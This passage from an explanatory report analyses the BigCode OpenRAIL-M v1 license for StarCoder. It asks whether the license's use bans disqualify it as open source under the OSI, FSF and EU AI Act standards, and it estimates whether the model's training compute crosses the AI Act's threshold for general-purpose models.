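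Evidence about people who share modified weights is more telling, because paragraph 5 clearly applies to them. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied how licenses change as developers build one model from another in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). They judged about 35% of the license sequences incompatible, and 19.3% of the incompatible sequences involved a switch from an AI license that bans certain uses to an ordinary license. That is roughly 7% of all sequences, far below the rates for applications.

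Version 1 of the license lets people share a fine-tuned model under a different license if they keep the use bans. A fine-tuned StarCoder labeled "Apache 2.0" may be in breach, since Apache 2.0 contains no use bans, but the uploader may have added them in a separate file. An auditor would have to read the terms in the repository to find out.

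## Does the license count as open source?

BigCode and its critics agree that v1 is not an open source license in the established sense. BigCode says in its FAQ that v1 falls outside the Open Source Initiative's definition "because it has some restrictions on the use of the model". They disagree about whether that definition suits AI models and what to call a release like StarCoder, whose training data and source code are public but whose weights come with fourteen bans on use.

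### Why v1 fails the existing tests

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria for licenses. Under criterion 6, a license may not stop anyone from using a program in a particular field of endeavor, such as business or genetic research. The Critical Science Reading Group identifies this as the criterion that OpenRAIL licenses fail. The conflict is clearest where v1 restricts activities in fields such as medicine and policing.

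Criterion 5, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups, is less of a problem. BigCode offers v1 to everyone on the same terms, including police forces and weapons makers, and restricts only how the model is used.

The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over their software, applies an older and simpler test. Its "freedom 0" is the freedom to run a program as one wishes, for any purpose. Every ban in Attachment A conflicts with it, even the ban on breaking the law. If a country outlawed strong encryption, a programmer there who used StarCoder to write a secure messaging tool for journalists would breach v1 as well as the local law, although many people would call the tool a good use of the model. Under an open source license, the programmer would breach only the local law.

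### What BigCode means by "open"

BigCode uses "open" to mean free reuse, including commercial reuse, except for the banned uses. In the preamble of the interim license, BigCode writes that permissive open source licenses inspired its grant of intellectual property rights. So BigCode adopted the open source approach to price and copying, but left out the freedom to use the work for any purpose.

Li and colleagues were similarly careful in the StarCoder paper, calling the release "open-access". The term comes from academic publishing, where it means that anyone can read an article for free, and it is a weaker claim than "open source". ifrOSS, a German institute for open source law, has a comparable category. Its *Open AI Licenses* lists the BLOOM license among those that allow extensive reuse of AI models without necessarily meeting the free software or open source definitions, and notes that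 no definition of "open AI" has yet emerged.

### Should the definition bend for AI?

The case for use bans starts from the choice a developer faces before release. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, the 2024 paper by McDuff and colleagues, argues that creators often have to release their work without restrictions or not at all, which it presents as a choice between openness and responsible use. The RAIL Initiative's website, Responsible AI Licenses, calls this a "moral dilemma" that can hold back the spread of research. If a license with bans persuades a cautious developer to publish weights it would otherwise have kept private, almost everyone gains access, and only people with a forbidden purpose are worse off than under a permissive license.

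The strength of this argument depends on what the developer would have done without the bans. Several laboratories have released language models under permissive licenses despite the same dilemma. In its FAQ, BigCode doesn't say that it would have withheld StarCoder without the bans.

A second argument is that models differ from programs. The Turing Way's *Machine Learning Model Licenses*, a chapter in a handbook on research practice, calls open source licenses "ill-adapted" to responsible use because they don't take a model's technical nature and capabilities into account. One set of weights can generate a sorting function, a phishing email or a medical opinion, but a compiler or an operating system can also serve almost any purpose, and the people who wrote the Open Source Definition knew that. The argument is stronger as a claim about degree, because a capable model leaves less for a malicious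 user to do.

Alek Tarkowski of the Open Future Foundation, a think tank on open sharing, thinks the existing definitions may need to change. In *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, he argues that whether a RAIL counts as open today matters less than whether the open movement should "embrace responsible licensing as a flavor of open". One of his reasons is that developers built face recognition datasets from openly licensed photographs, which he calls unethical. He also reports doubts about responsible licensing, including the view of John Weitzmann of Wikimedia that use restrictions are ineffective.

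The Open Source Initiative (OSI) took up the question in a webinar series in September 2023. One session, *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, brought together Daniel McDuff, Danish Contractor, Luis Villa and Jenny Lee. The last three co-wrote v1, and McDuff had written with Contractor and Lee on use restrictions in AI licenses, so the panel had no obvious outside critic. Even so, the discussion included the view that AI developers should leave the term "open source" alone and call models with use restrictions something else, such as "responsible source". The OSI's summary attributes that view only to "some". The people who helped write v1 may not all want the definition changed, and BigCode's FAQ doesn't ask for it.

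### What the OSI decided

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) settled its position over the following year. In October and November 2023 it held workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa to adapt the principles of free software to AI. The participants wrote that people must be able to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", and the OSI kept that wording in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, finished in October 2024. Villa, Contractor, Lee and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, all co-authors of v1 and on the other side of the debate, had already spoken on OSI panels in the first phase of the project.

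The OSI was more flexible about training data than about use restrictions. Its definition requires developers to give detailed information about the data but not to release all of it, which the OSI calls the most contentious outcome of the process. A developer that bans even one use doesn't qualify, even if it publishes everything.

The OSI also had volunteers check existing systems against drafts of the definition. Pythia, OLMo, T5, Amber and CrystalCoder passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components. The OSI concluded that BLOOM, Falcon and StarCoder2, which uses v1 of the BigCode license, would pass if their developers changed the licenses.

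Little evidence supports this finding. Most volunteers couldn't finish their reviews because they had trouble finding the necessary documents. The OSI names the reviewers of 13 systems, but not of StarCoder2, so it is unclear who assessed it or how thoroughly. The finding is still plausible, given how much BigCode publishes about its models. The OSI now prefers to certify licenses rather than whole systems, partly because the reviews were so difficult.

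### Openness by degrees

Mixtral shows why some scholars dislike a single yes-or-no label. Its developer, the French company Mistral, released the weights under Apache 2.0, which bans no uses, but kept the training data secret. Mixtral's license is open source by the ordinary test for software licenses, unlike StarCoder's. Yet a researcher who wants to know whether a model copied a function from someone's repository can search StarCoder's training data but not Mixtral's.

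Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the division of AI into "open" and "closed" a dangerous oversimplification that policymakers and scholars inherited from open source software. A program's source code gives a skilled user most of what they need to study and change it, but an AI model has weights, code and data, each of which can be open or closed.

Whether StarCoder or Mixtral is more open then depends on what someone wants to do. StarCoder is better for studying how training data affects output, and Mixtral is better for a company that doesn't want to check its product against a list of banned uses. This is a good reason to describe releases component by component. It is a weaker reason to call v1 open source, because the label means specifically that people can use the work for any purpose, and under v1 they can't.

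### The objections to use bans

That assurance is useful when people combine software from many sources. The GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* describes a hypothetical computer on which many programs carry use restrictions. Before each task, the owner would have to check the licenses of the programs involved and of the hundreds of components they call on. The essay predicts that most users would switch to proprietary software.

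The first part of this argument applies well to v1. A company might combine StarCoder with a speech model and an image model under other RAILs, each with a slightly different list of banned uses. Because v1 lets people who share the model reword the bans, even two coding assistants built on StarCoder could have different terms.

The prediction about proprietary software fits AI less well. Proprietary models usually come with use restrictions too, and BigCode's FAQ cites OpenAI's Usage Policies as an example. A company that wants to avoid such terms would do better with a model under Apache 2.0.

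In July 2023, the lawyer Kate Downing criticized the ethical rules in RAILs as vague, which she thought would probably make some of the rules unenforceable in court. She also raised copyright misuse, a US doctrine that can stop owners from enforcing a copyright they have used to control things beyond its scope. Mitchell (2023) replied the same month by asking which rule of contract law makes a vague term unenforceable. He had heard similar claims about other unusual licenses, including the Server Side Public License from the database company MongoDB, and noted that Downing went on to assume for the rest of her post that the restrictions would hold.

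Mitchell's argument is stronger on contract law. Courts interpret unclear terms all the time, and a judge is more likely to read a vague ban narrowly than to ignore it. But vague bans burden users even if every ban is enforceable. A programmer who publishes a harmless function written by StarCoder has to work out whether the disclosure ban requires a notice, and the FAQ and the license differ on this. Under an open source license, that programmer wouldn't need to ask whether the purpose was allowed.

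Some companies committed to open source were more welcoming. GitLab, whose software development platform combines an open source core with paid features, approved of BigScience OpenRAIL-M, with reservations, in *RAIL-M is an imperfectly good start for AI model licenses* (2023). BigCode had already revised that license to make v1, so GitLab's assessment only partly applies to v1.

The harshest criticism came from the Free Software Foundation in April 2026. *RAIL* (wxie, 2026) reproduces the summary of the foundation's post, which calls any software license that denies users their freedom "by definition nonfree and unethical". That such a license is nonfree follows directly from freedom 0, but the claim that it is unethical requires further argument. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes several such arguments from the post.

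One of the Free Software Foundation's objections is that RAILs don't require the release of everything users need to control their computing, which includes the complete training data, the training settings, the trained model and the source code. This is true of v1's text. A company can fine-tune StarCoder on secret data and share the result, as long as it documents the changes and keeps the use restrictions. But MIT and Apache 2.0 don't require anyone to publish source code either, and the foundation accepts both as free software licenses. The objection also doesn't apply to StarCoder itself, since BigCode published the weights, the code and the data. The foundation's standard for data is stricter than the OSI's. It won't call a machine learning application free unless the training data is free too, though FOSS Force reports that the foundation allows that using a nonfree system might be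 acceptable in some cases.

The foundation also argues that use bans give developers power over users and keep people from using a program for the common good. It would rather see governments and communities support free tools, and developers release programs under strong copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a program to pass on the same freedoms. Some commenters on Slashdot replied that copyleft licenses are full of restrictions themselves. Those restrictions mostly apply to people who share a program, whereas v1 also governs private use of the model. Like copyleft, v1 requires people to pass on its terms, but the foundation objects to the terms themselves.

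The foundation is right in principle about power over users, because v1 lets a developer decide which lawful purposes are acceptable. The practical effect depends on the restriction. Few people lose a valuable freedom when they can't use StarCoder to make ransomware, but the duty to label harmless code affects ordinary programmers.

### What depends on the label in EU law

Whether a license counts as open source can change a developer's legal duties in the European Union. The EU's AI Act has imposed obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2025, but it exempts providers of some open source models from part of them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated July 18, explain how the Commission interprets these rules.

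A model has to count as general-purpose before the exemption matters. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the main indicator is that the model can generate language, images or video and that its training took more than 10^23 operations. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token of training data. StarCoder has 15.5 billion parameters and saw 1.035 trillion tokens, including the extra Python, which gives:

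6 × (15.5 × 10^9) × (1.035 × 10^12) ≈ 9.6 × 10^22

That is about 4% below the threshold, which is too close to be decisive. The rule of thumb leaves out the computation used to compare tokens within a passage, and StarCoder handles long passages, so the true figure may be above 10^23. The Commission may also treat a model below the threshold as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well, or exclude one above it that is too specialized. BigCode could argue that StarCoder is too specialized because it was made mainly for code.

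StarCoder2 is a clearer case. BigCode trained the largest version, which has 15 billion parameters, on more than four trillion tokens, using roughly 4 × 10^23 operations. SantaCoder is far too small to reach the threshold.

To qualify for the exemption, a model must have what the European Commission calls a "truly free and open-source license", one that allows "access, use, modification, and distribution without monetisation". The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the model must not pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. StarCoder and StarCoder2 meet the publication conditions and fall below the compute threshold.

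v1 may not meet the AI Act's standard for an open-source license. It allows all four activities free of charge, and many of its bans protect the same interests as the Act, such as safety and freedom from discrimination. But the word "truly" suggests a strict standard, v1 does not allow every use, and BigCode has said in writing that v1 isn't open source by the best-known definition. The Commission's FAQ doesn't say whether a license can forbid some uses and still qualify. Even if the Commission accepts limits aimed at serious harm, the disclosure ban alone could disqualify the license, because it also covers code that harms nobody.

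A provider that relies on v1 for the exemption is therefore taking a risk that the guidelines can't entirely remove. The guidelines bind the Commission's enforcement in practice, but they aren't law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Losing the exemption would create relatively little extra work for BigCode. It would have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, and, if the provider is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. BigCode already publishes much of the information required. Even exempt providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Because BigCode released both models before August 2025, it has until August 2, 2027 to comply.

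*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) notes that the Act also fully or partly exempts models developed for research. BigCode calls itself a research project, but it couldn't count on this exemption because it released its models for commercial use as well.

Most companies that fine-tune StarCoder don't need either exemption. The Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. BigCode's own extra training on Python used about 3%.
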